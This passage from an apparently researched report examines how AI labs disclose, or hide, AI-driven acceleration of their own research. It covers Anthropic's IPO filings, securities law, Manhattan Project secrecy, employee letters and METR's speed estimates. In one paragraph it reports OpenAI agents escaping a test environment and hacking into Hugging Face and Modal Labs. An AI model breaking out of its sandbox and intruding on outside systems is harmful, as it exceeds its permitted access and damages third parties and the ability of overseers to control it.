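Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, or what methods were behind the speed-up. METR had seen forecasts for future models during its investigation, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing them on. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is the problem Bhattacharya and Ritter described, in which the evidence that would convince investors would also help rivals.

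A determination based on forecasts is an opinion, and opinions are judged less strictly than statements of fact under securities law. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be misleading if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Anthropic's investors have no way to check the basis of its opinion, and they may never see the forecasts without a lawsuit or an SEC inquiry.

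Wang and Soni report that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety either, although it told investors that the work was resource-intensive and its returns uncertain. Their best clue was a statement Anthropic made outside the prospectus, earlier in September, that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

Mowshowitz's complaint was more about emphasis. He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the difficulty of controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A third of the filing was about risks, but a long list can obscure the most serious one.

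Anthropic was eventually much more exact about its contracts. National Law Review found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first draft, in all five confidential amendments and in the October S-1. On November 2 Anthropic filled it in, with a total of $895.4 billion. Accountants have detailed rules for counting lease payments and purchase commitments, and the SEC's staff can insist on the numbers. No such rules exist for research speed, so a company can meet its disclosure duties on that subject with a paragraph of prose.

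### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, went public five months before Anthropic. It submitted its draft confidentially on April 1 and published its prospectus on May 20, according to Investor.bg's *AI гигантът Anthropic е подал тайно документи за IPO в САЩ*. Its shares began trading on June 12. Wang and Soni counted around 38 pages of risk factors in a 277-page main body, about half as many as in Anthropic's draft.

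The page counts don't reveal much about candor. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and investors valued the whole company at $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The *Basic* test weighs an event against the whole company, so a speed-up at xAI would have to be larger than one at Anthropic to matter as much to shareholders. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, can make the same argument more strongly.

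SpaceX's prospectus disclosed terms of Anthropic's agreement to rent computing capacity at a SpaceX data center in Memphis, including the monthly payment, the end date of May 2029, and each side's right to cancel with 90 days' notice. At the time, Anthropic had not yet submitted even a confidential draft of its own prospectus. A lab's suppliers can have their own disclosure duties, so a large contract with a listed company may become public when the supplier reports it. Such contracts are a better guide to a lab's costs than to its technical progress, though a sudden order for more chips would be a clue to that progress.

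OpenAI filed a confidential draft on June 8, a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook (2026). KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had put its plans on hold, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a listing in 2026 "ill-advised" amid concern about AI safety. Its drafts need not become public unless it goes ahead. In the meantime, OpenAI can choose what to publish about its research, if anything, subject to the law against fraud. Investors have no equivalent document for comparing its acceleration with Anthropic's.

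The listing rules therefore apply only to labs that decide to list, and a lab with something to hide can delay listing. This seriously limits the claim that funding forces labs to disclose acceleration. But a lab that delays must raise the money elsewhere, and few private investors can supply tens of billions of dollars at a time.

### Warning or sales talk

A company that warns investors its research may soon double in speed is also telling them its products may soon be much better, so skeptics can fairly treat the warning as advertising. Mowshowitz reads the warning as a description of the business plan, so it would be odd if it frightened investors away. CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

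Legal liability is a weaker answer to this than it first appears. Companies rarely get into trouble for warning too much, because an investor can hardly sue over a disaster that didn't happen. Long risk sections are there partly to protect the company from lawsuits. A lab that put a vague remark about acceleration among 93 pages of dangers would have protected itself and made itself sound impressive, with almost no downside.

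Anthropic's second amendment was riskier than that because it made a positive claim that the company had met its threshold. Buyers who paid more because of the claim could sue if the company had no reasonable basis for it and the price fell. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Under Section 11, buyers could recover roughly the value of the public sale at most, which was up to $64.4 billion on the November 10 terms. That liability gives lawyers reason to read the wording carefully but much less reason to make it precise, since a claim about unnamed future models at an unstated date is very hard to disprove.

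The claim also brought Anthropic extra work and criticism outside court. Under its policy, the company plans to respond to the threshold by keeping extensive records of its AI development work, doing ambitious security research and systematically testing its models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself.

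The best evidence that the filings were more than advertising is Anthropic's admission that it had failed to notice earlier accelerations in time. That is awkward for a company that presents itself as the careful one to tell prospective shareholders, and it doesn't make the research sound any faster. Anthropic most likely disclosed it for fear of telling investors a half-truth.

If the acceleration statement was meant to raise the price, it had no obvious effect. Reports in October put the likely valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, but the top of the November price range implied about $1.02 trillion. The comparison proves little about how investors took the news, because Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter and bankers often set an initial range low, but it does suggest that investors were not paying a large premium for it.

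### After the listing

On November 30, eleven days after trading was due to start, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model, would begin in January at the earliest instead of November. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

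The delay matters to shareholders because Anthropic had told them that new models drive its revenue. If the company had already decided on the delay when it sold the shares, buyers could argue that the prospectus should have mentioned it. Amodei's announcement doesn't make clear when the company decided. The founders had written to investors that safe development might require slowing down, especially if AI was speeding up progress. That warning would help Anthropic's defense, but a general warning protects a company less if it has already made the specific decision.

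Section 11 will protect fewer and fewer of Anthropic's shareholders. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court limited it to people who can show that their shares came from the registered sale. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the others that bought shares privately alongside the listing can't use it. Earlier shareholders can start selling at about 23 different dates or events, according to National Law Review. Once their shares mix with the new ones, buyers on the exchange will rarely be able to tell which kind they bought.

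After the prospectus, a company updates its shareholders through periodic reports. Anthropic's next full report should be its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027, followed in mid-May by a quarterly report on the first three months of 2027. Managers must update the discussion of known trends in each report. A quarterly report must also include any material changes to the risk factors, and the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify it.

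Between reports, a company must announce certain events within four business days, such as a major contract or the departure of a chief executive, but faster research isn't one of them. If a lab's research sped up sharply the day after a quarterly report, its shareholders might hear nothing official for about three months, or somewhat longer if the annual report came next. That is still much shorter than the possible wait under the special access rules.

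Anthropic now has less freedom to stay silent about acceleration than a lab that has never mentioned it. If it wrote in March that it still expected a doubling when its own data already showed a tripling, the statement would be a half-truth, and the *Macquarie* ruling would not protect it. To remain safe, it must keep its account roughly current or drop the subject, and investors would notice the silence.

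Shareholders may also have to wait longer between reports. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in September 2025 that the agency would propose letting companies report every six months instead of every three.

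## What customers, recruits and employees learn

Shareholders may wait months for official news of an AI lab's research, but the lab's engineers see the work every day, and its customers can try each new model as soon as it goes on sale. A large project depends on such people, so it has to tell them something. The Manhattan Project filled its factories while telling most of its workers almost nothing. An AI lab would find that much harder, because the people it depends on can go elsewhere.

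### The bomb's workers

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). The peak understates how many people could have leaked something, because turnover was high. At Hanford, about a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. The operating staff at Oak Ridge left more slowly, at 6.6% a month, but at that rate a plant would lose more than half of its original workers in a year. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb during the war.

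Workers could leave safely because few of them knew what they had been making. Security rested on compartmentalization, a rule that gave each worker only the classified information the job required. The National Counterintelligence Center describes how officers also applied the rule to documents and equipment. They divided plant blueprints so that no single reader learned much, had companies make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, they gave workers a plausible but misleading explanation of the process.

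Officers also reviewed the stock registration statements that contractors filed with the SEC. SpaceX's prospectus, a filing of the same kind, revealed Anthropic's computing contract.

LIFE magazine reported in August 1945 that everyone at Oak Ridge had worked under threat of 10 years in prison or a $10,000 fine. The magazine guessed that a few dozen men knew the project's full meaning and that perhaps a thousand others knew it involved atoms. The true number was probably higher. An engineer who worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, told the oral history archive ADST that he and his colleagues all learned the purpose within a week of arriving. The New Mexico operations employed a couple of thousand people at most, and some senior scientists elsewhere also knew. Even if everyone in New Mexico knew, the informed share was only about 2% of the peak workforce.

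Recruiters therefore had to fill jobs they couldn't describe. When Bill Wilcox asked in his interview what he would do at Oak Ridge, the answer was "Secret! Secret, secret, secret!", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* The chemist Glenn Seaborg promised candidates something more important than the discovery of electricity and said he would explain when they arrived. He recalled that this almost always worked. Scientists came partly because they trusted the person asking, much as congressional leaders had trusted Marshall, while many factory workers came for the wages.

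For several months in 1944, government employment offices in Kansas offered qualified applicants no other job until they had definitely turned down Hanford.

The scientists who knew the project's purpose lived under much tighter control. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a fence nine and a half feet high around the Los Alamos laboratory and another around the whole community. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail, and security staff listened to some long-distance calls. Until the fall of 1944, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Inside the fence, people could talk fairly freely. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a weekly colloquium on technical problems, and when Groves complained, they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Hardly anyone on the project both knew its purpose and was free to quit and go home, as workers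 at Oak Ridge were.

Manhattan Project investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked secret information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most seem to have been careless talk. Security officers usually reprimanded offenders, mentioned the Espionage Act and warned them not to do it again. In 1943 they traced several alarming sermons about uranium 235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

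The Manhattan Project's security measures did much worse against spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, and security officers caught neither during the war. Both men knew the project's purpose, had security clearances and lived inside the fenced site.

Some of the scientists said compartmentalization also slowed the research. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that if the people holding the relevant facts had been allowed to compare them, they could have realized 18 months earlier that the project could make enough uranium 235 for bombs. Groves thought the rule made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Neither man was a neutral witness. The physicist Edward Condon found the rules so depressing that he left Los Alamos after about a month and returned to Westinghouse. An AI researcher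 who felt the same way could go to a rival lab.

### The F-117's pilots and mechanics

The Air Force put its first stealth fighters in a small unit with a cover story. The 4450th Tactical Group, activated in October 1979, officially tested electronics for an older attack jet, the A-7, according to the Nevada Aerospace Hall of Fame. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah*, the unit kept A-7s at Nellis Air Force Base and ran its operations there from two off-limits house trailers, and the Air Force forbade the unit's pilots to discuss the program with anyone.

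The fighters were at Tonopah, about 200 miles from Las Vegas. Mechanics flew there on chartered airliners and stayed for days at a time, as Lerback (2026) recounts in *Secrets, Sacrifice, and Stealth*. They couldn't tell their spouses where they worked, and some couldn't even mention the weather. Military discipline made this secrecy easier to enforce than it would be in a company, because a sergeant can't resign at two weeks' notice. Yet a month after the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift*, called it one of the military's "worst-kept secrets". Crashes and test flights had given reporters a lot of information, regardless of what the crews said at home.

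### Customers and outside testers

AI labs sell the models they are trying to improve, and customers start testing a new model within hours of its release. Researchers, rival labs and hobbyists usually run standard tests on it within days, so a lab that exaggerates what its model can do is likely to be embarrassed quickly.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Users noticed that Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation instead of the one it had released. Within about a week the site ranked the released version 32nd.

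Testing of this kind measures how good a model is but gives little evidence of how the lab made it. Suppose a lab's models improve by 10 points on some test every six months, then by 20 in the next six. AI may have doubled the speed of the research, or the lab may have bought more chips or saved up improvements from the previous year.

A lab could also hide a real doubling in its rate of progress. If it kept releasing models that were only 10 points better every six months, its best internal model would be 10 points ahead of the one on sale after six months and 20 points ahead after a year. Customers would see the usual progress. The lab would lose sales that the better model could have won, and it would lose more as the gap grew, especially if a rival released something better.

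Customers can also look for clues in prices. If a lab cuts the price of a given level of performance much faster than before, its methods may be improving faster. But the lab may also be accepting a lower profit to win customers, and outsiders can't see its margin on each model.

Sometimes an unreleased system's first test outside the lab is an accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The public learned that OpenAI had an unreleased system more capable than its newest product because of the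 break-ins.

### Recruits

Experienced AI researchers are scarce, and labs compete for them openly. In June 2025 Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his new AI group would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Researchers want computing power for their experiments, and a lab can advertise it without revealing its methods. The data centers are hard to hide anyway.

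Acceleration could be an even better selling point. A researcher choosing between two labs would like to know that one of them has AI systems that can run experiments overnight. The lab can show these systems to a serious candidate under a confidentiality agreement, but a candidate who then joins a rival still knows what the systems can do. If a lab shows its internal tools to 200 candidates a year and hires 120, the other 80 probably work at competing labs or soon will. Knowing that the method works can make them useful there, even if they keep to the agreement.

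Seaborg could refuse to explain the job because nobody else, except perhaps in Germany or the Soviet Union, was offering physicists a chance to work on an atomic bomb. An AI lab that refused to explain its jobs would probably still attract a few people who admired its founders, but it would lose many others to labs that answered their questions.

### Employees who leave or speak out

Several of the leading labs are based in California, which generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. John Schulman helped found OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI to become chief scientist of Meta's AI group. Researchers who change labs must leave documents behind, but they still have a fair idea of how fast the old lab was moving, though that knowledge gradually goes out of date.

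Schulman and Zhao are both near the top of the list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to Nolan, they specifically raised the risk of AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

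akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 signers. Anthropic had 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The remaining 18 worked at other companies, including Thinking Machines and the London lab Inherent, which SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) also names. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324.

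In the summer of 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists also protested, drafting the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, which asked officials to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. Neither document reached the public before Hiroshima. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" could address the public at once, and they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Support from company leaders makes the letter weaker evidence of dissent, since most signers ran little risk by agreeing with their bosses, though 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, writing that at some point acceleration "may be so high that the world will need to pace" progress. The letter is good evidence that many insiders took acceleration seriously, but outsiders couldn't tell from it whether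 research at any of their labs had sped up by 10% or 200%.

Employees of rival labs had already joined together over another issue, the Defense Department's demands for fewer limits on military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that the government's pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Through letters like these, the staff of one lab learn what people at another think, and employers can't easily prevent it.

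Some employees protest by resigning. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks and later signed "Pacing the Frontier". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Such statements show that a well-placed person is worried, but they seldom include measurements because the writer is usually still bound by a confidentiality agreement.

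Most lab employees also own shares or rights to them. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Staff who are about to sell want investors to hear good news, but those who can't sell their shares yet have more reason to keep information from rivals.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares had made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the practice, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

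### What the law lets them say

Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the following month. They argued that because governments had little oversight of the companies, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet.

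These agreements are contracts, so an employee who tells a reporter how fast the research is going risks dismissal and a lawsuit, but not normally prison. Stealing trade secrets, however, is a crime with a maximum sentence of 10 years, the same maximum that Oak Ridge workers faced. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI computing systems.

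A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop an employee from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. Federal law also lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Another law protects employees of publicly listed companies from retaliation for reporting fraud against shareholders.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects more than reports of lawbreaking. It also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at the largest developers when they tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger that could lead to a catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage.

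Suppose an engineer at a publicly traded lab knows that AI has tripled its research speed. If the company told investors in its latest quarterly report to expect a doubling someday, she can report the discrepancy to the SEC. If the company has said nothing and no rule required it to, she may have nothing to report, because doing research quickly is not illegal. She could still go to the attorney general if she thought the speed was creating a specific danger and her job included assessing such risks. None of these laws clearly protects her if she goes to a newspaper.

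The laws therefore send information about acceleration only to officials, if to anyone. The public would learn of it only if officials acted on it openly or someone broke a confidentiality agreement.

### What each group can tell the outside world

| Who | What they learn about capability | What they learn about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and testers | How good the model on sale is, within days | Very little, though faster releases or price cuts are a hint |
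| Recruits | Whatever the lab shows them, perhaps including unreleased work | How much faster they might work there, in the lab's telling |
| Most employees | How good the models in internal use are | The speed of their own team |
| Research leaders | How good the best internal model is | The lab's own estimate for the whole company |
| Rivals who hire former staff | How good the internal models were when the person left | A dated impression of the pace, and perhaps of the methods |

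Most AI lab employees know less about how much research is accelerating than their position suggests. Code output is a poor measure of research speed, so a programmer who finishes twice as much code as last year may wrongly conclude that the lab is moving twice as fast. Averaging several hundred employees' impressions might give a useful estimate, but outsiders hear only a few, mostly from people with strong feelings about the company.

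Labs have also begun to limit what their own staff know. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that when OpenAI was developing a model code-named Strawberry, employees working on it had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in a shared office. This practice, which the newspaper called "tenting", is a mild form of compartmentalization, without fences or censors. It probably protects methods better than it protects news of a general speed-up, because hundreds of people would notice if their own AI tools suddenly did a week's work overnight.

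After the breach in July, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the system involved and closed it to its own researchers. The company did this for safety, but it could use the same steps to hide a model.

When a lab chooses who can use a model, other customers learn less about it. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after US officials decided that its abilities resembled those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models. Ordinary customers couldn't measure what the most powerful version could do, but they could guess that it was unusually strong because the government had stepped in. If a lab restricted access on its own initiative and told only a few customers, the others would have less evidence of the model's strength.

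Outsiders used to learn a great deal about AI labs' methods from published papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had since begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

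A sudden stop in publication can also reveal secret work. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, which suggested to him that the Americans were working on a bomb. An AI lab that stopped publishing on one subject might alert its rivals in the same way. But the leading labs now all publish less about their methods than they once did, so a new gap is harder to notice.

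## What labs publish about AI speeding up their own research, and what stays inside

While AI labs were publishing fewer papers about their methods, Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2026 to release internal measurements of how much their own AI systems contribute to research. Anthropic also let outside investigators study its pace of progress.

A lab could disclose how capable its best model is, how fast its research is progressing, and how much of that speed is due to AI. Only the last measures AI's acceleration of research. A lab could truthfully publish a test score, or say that its research had become twice as fast, without revealing how much AI had contributed.

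### Code and the work Claude "leads"

Many of the published figures instead measure how much work AI does. The best known is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, which was more than 80% in May 2026. *When AI builds itself*, a post Anthropic published that June, explains that this figure counts lines merged into production code that the company's tracking system could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. In January a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the share was between 70% and 90%. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that the share would reach 90% within three to six months. According to *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, it had not done so about seven months after his prediction.

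Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate such gains. Anthropic also reported that human review of code had become a bottleneck.

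The same post describes two tests that come closer to research. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and tries to make it run as fast as possible while passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up in real training.

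For the other test, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from the previous November. In 127 other cases where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore often avoid a mistake that someone had already made, which is useful but falls well short of directing research.

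On September 17 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

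Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher and that none of the areas measured had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged using its own models to make them.

The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change in Claude's abilities, since a modest improvement could move many tasks from AL3 to AL4. The 26% also doesn't translate directly into a speedup. If the index measured working time, and Claude made that 26% instantaneous and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude helps with most of the other work too, or smaller if experiments have to wait for chips.

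### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI could plausibly have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern-level assistant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an assistant as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

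MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that in 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted the intern to handle complete packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments. The 2026 definition may be an easier target. It doesn't mention proposing experiments, and OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

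Most of OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August its research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These numbers could mean that agents do a great deal of valuable work, or that researchers have enough computing to let them waste effort.

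OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition.

Two small changes may be the most persuasive evidence. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and a team stopped holding its office hours for troubleshooting. Both are hard to explain unless people are getting help elsewhere.

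OpenAI didn't say how many times faster its research had become. It wrote that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the measures of use, but that the findings fit a widespread internal impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". The same day, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "based on internal results", which he didn't describe, he strongly expected the pace to be sustainable into recursive self-improvement.

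### Estimating the speed

Anthropic has been more willing to estimate how much AI speeds up its research, mainly in the reports its safety policy requires. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also drew on non-public internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

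In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

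The figures in system cards rose that autumn. According to thezvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones, estimated about 1.7.

METR's own investigation was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

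Using AECI, Anthropic's version of a public capability index that combines many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

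METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the lab's speed rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the lab would have reached about 1.18 without the extra help. AI would then have made the research about 1.6 times as fast, not counting whatever help it already gave before October 2025. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's "about twice" could therefore both be right, because Anthropic was comparing the lab's speed with what it would be without AI, while METR was comparing it with the lab's own past speed.

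Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gathered the answers from interviews and informal Slack polls. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason not to treat employees' productivity estimates as measures of research speed.

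Skeptics have objected to the data and to what people infer from it. Noahpinion points out in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that METR used Anthropic's index instead of the better-known public one, and that outsiders can't see the underlying data. Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a guest essay from September, that AI's improvement of itself would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to become self-sustaining. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These last two arguments are mostly about whether acceleration will sustain itself, and a lab could be twice as fast for a year and still run into diminishing returns.

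Naam also saw no sign in September of AI progress as a whole accelerating. Other informed outsiders were cautious too. In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to thezvi. These views were defensible on the evidence they had. Naam had written that "we need better data", and Anthropic had that data internally. Someone who looked only at released models could conclude that there had been a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change, but the internal models rule that out.

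thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, responds that nobody should have needed METR, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their pace for months. That is true of the general message. But a company preparing to sell shares has an obvious motive to sound fast, so readers had some reason to discount what it said until someone without that motive had seen the numbers.

### What outsiders can check

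Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other investigators might have read it differently.

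| Published figure | What it measures | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes more than 80% of merged code (Anthropic) | Amount of work | Anthropic's code records |
| Claude leads 26% of AI research work (Anthropic) | Amount of work | Slack messages, internal documents and the models' ratings of them |
| 3.1 days of agent work per human workday (OpenAI) | Amount of use | OpenAI's usage logs |
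| Progress 1.9 times as fast (METR) | Research speed | Test scores of unreleased models |
| About 80% of the acceleration due to AI (METR) | AI's part in the speed | Redacted evidence, plus an estimate of how the lab would have done without AI |
| Staff 12 times as productive (METR) | Employees' opinions | The poll answers, and a comparison with staff working without AI |

Outsiders can't verify any of these figures from public information. The 1.9 is the best supported because METR calculated it, but METR depended on Anthropic for the scores.

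### Models that stayed inside

Customers can't test a model until it goes on sale, but a few specialists sometimes can. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the risks, published in the first half of 2026.

The table lists models that labs used before releasing them, or had not released when the public heard of them. The date of first use is often the hardest to find.

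| Model | First known use, or end of training | First public word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | March 2026 or earlier | Late March 2026, through a leak | Probably weeks |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | July 2026 | November 5, 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
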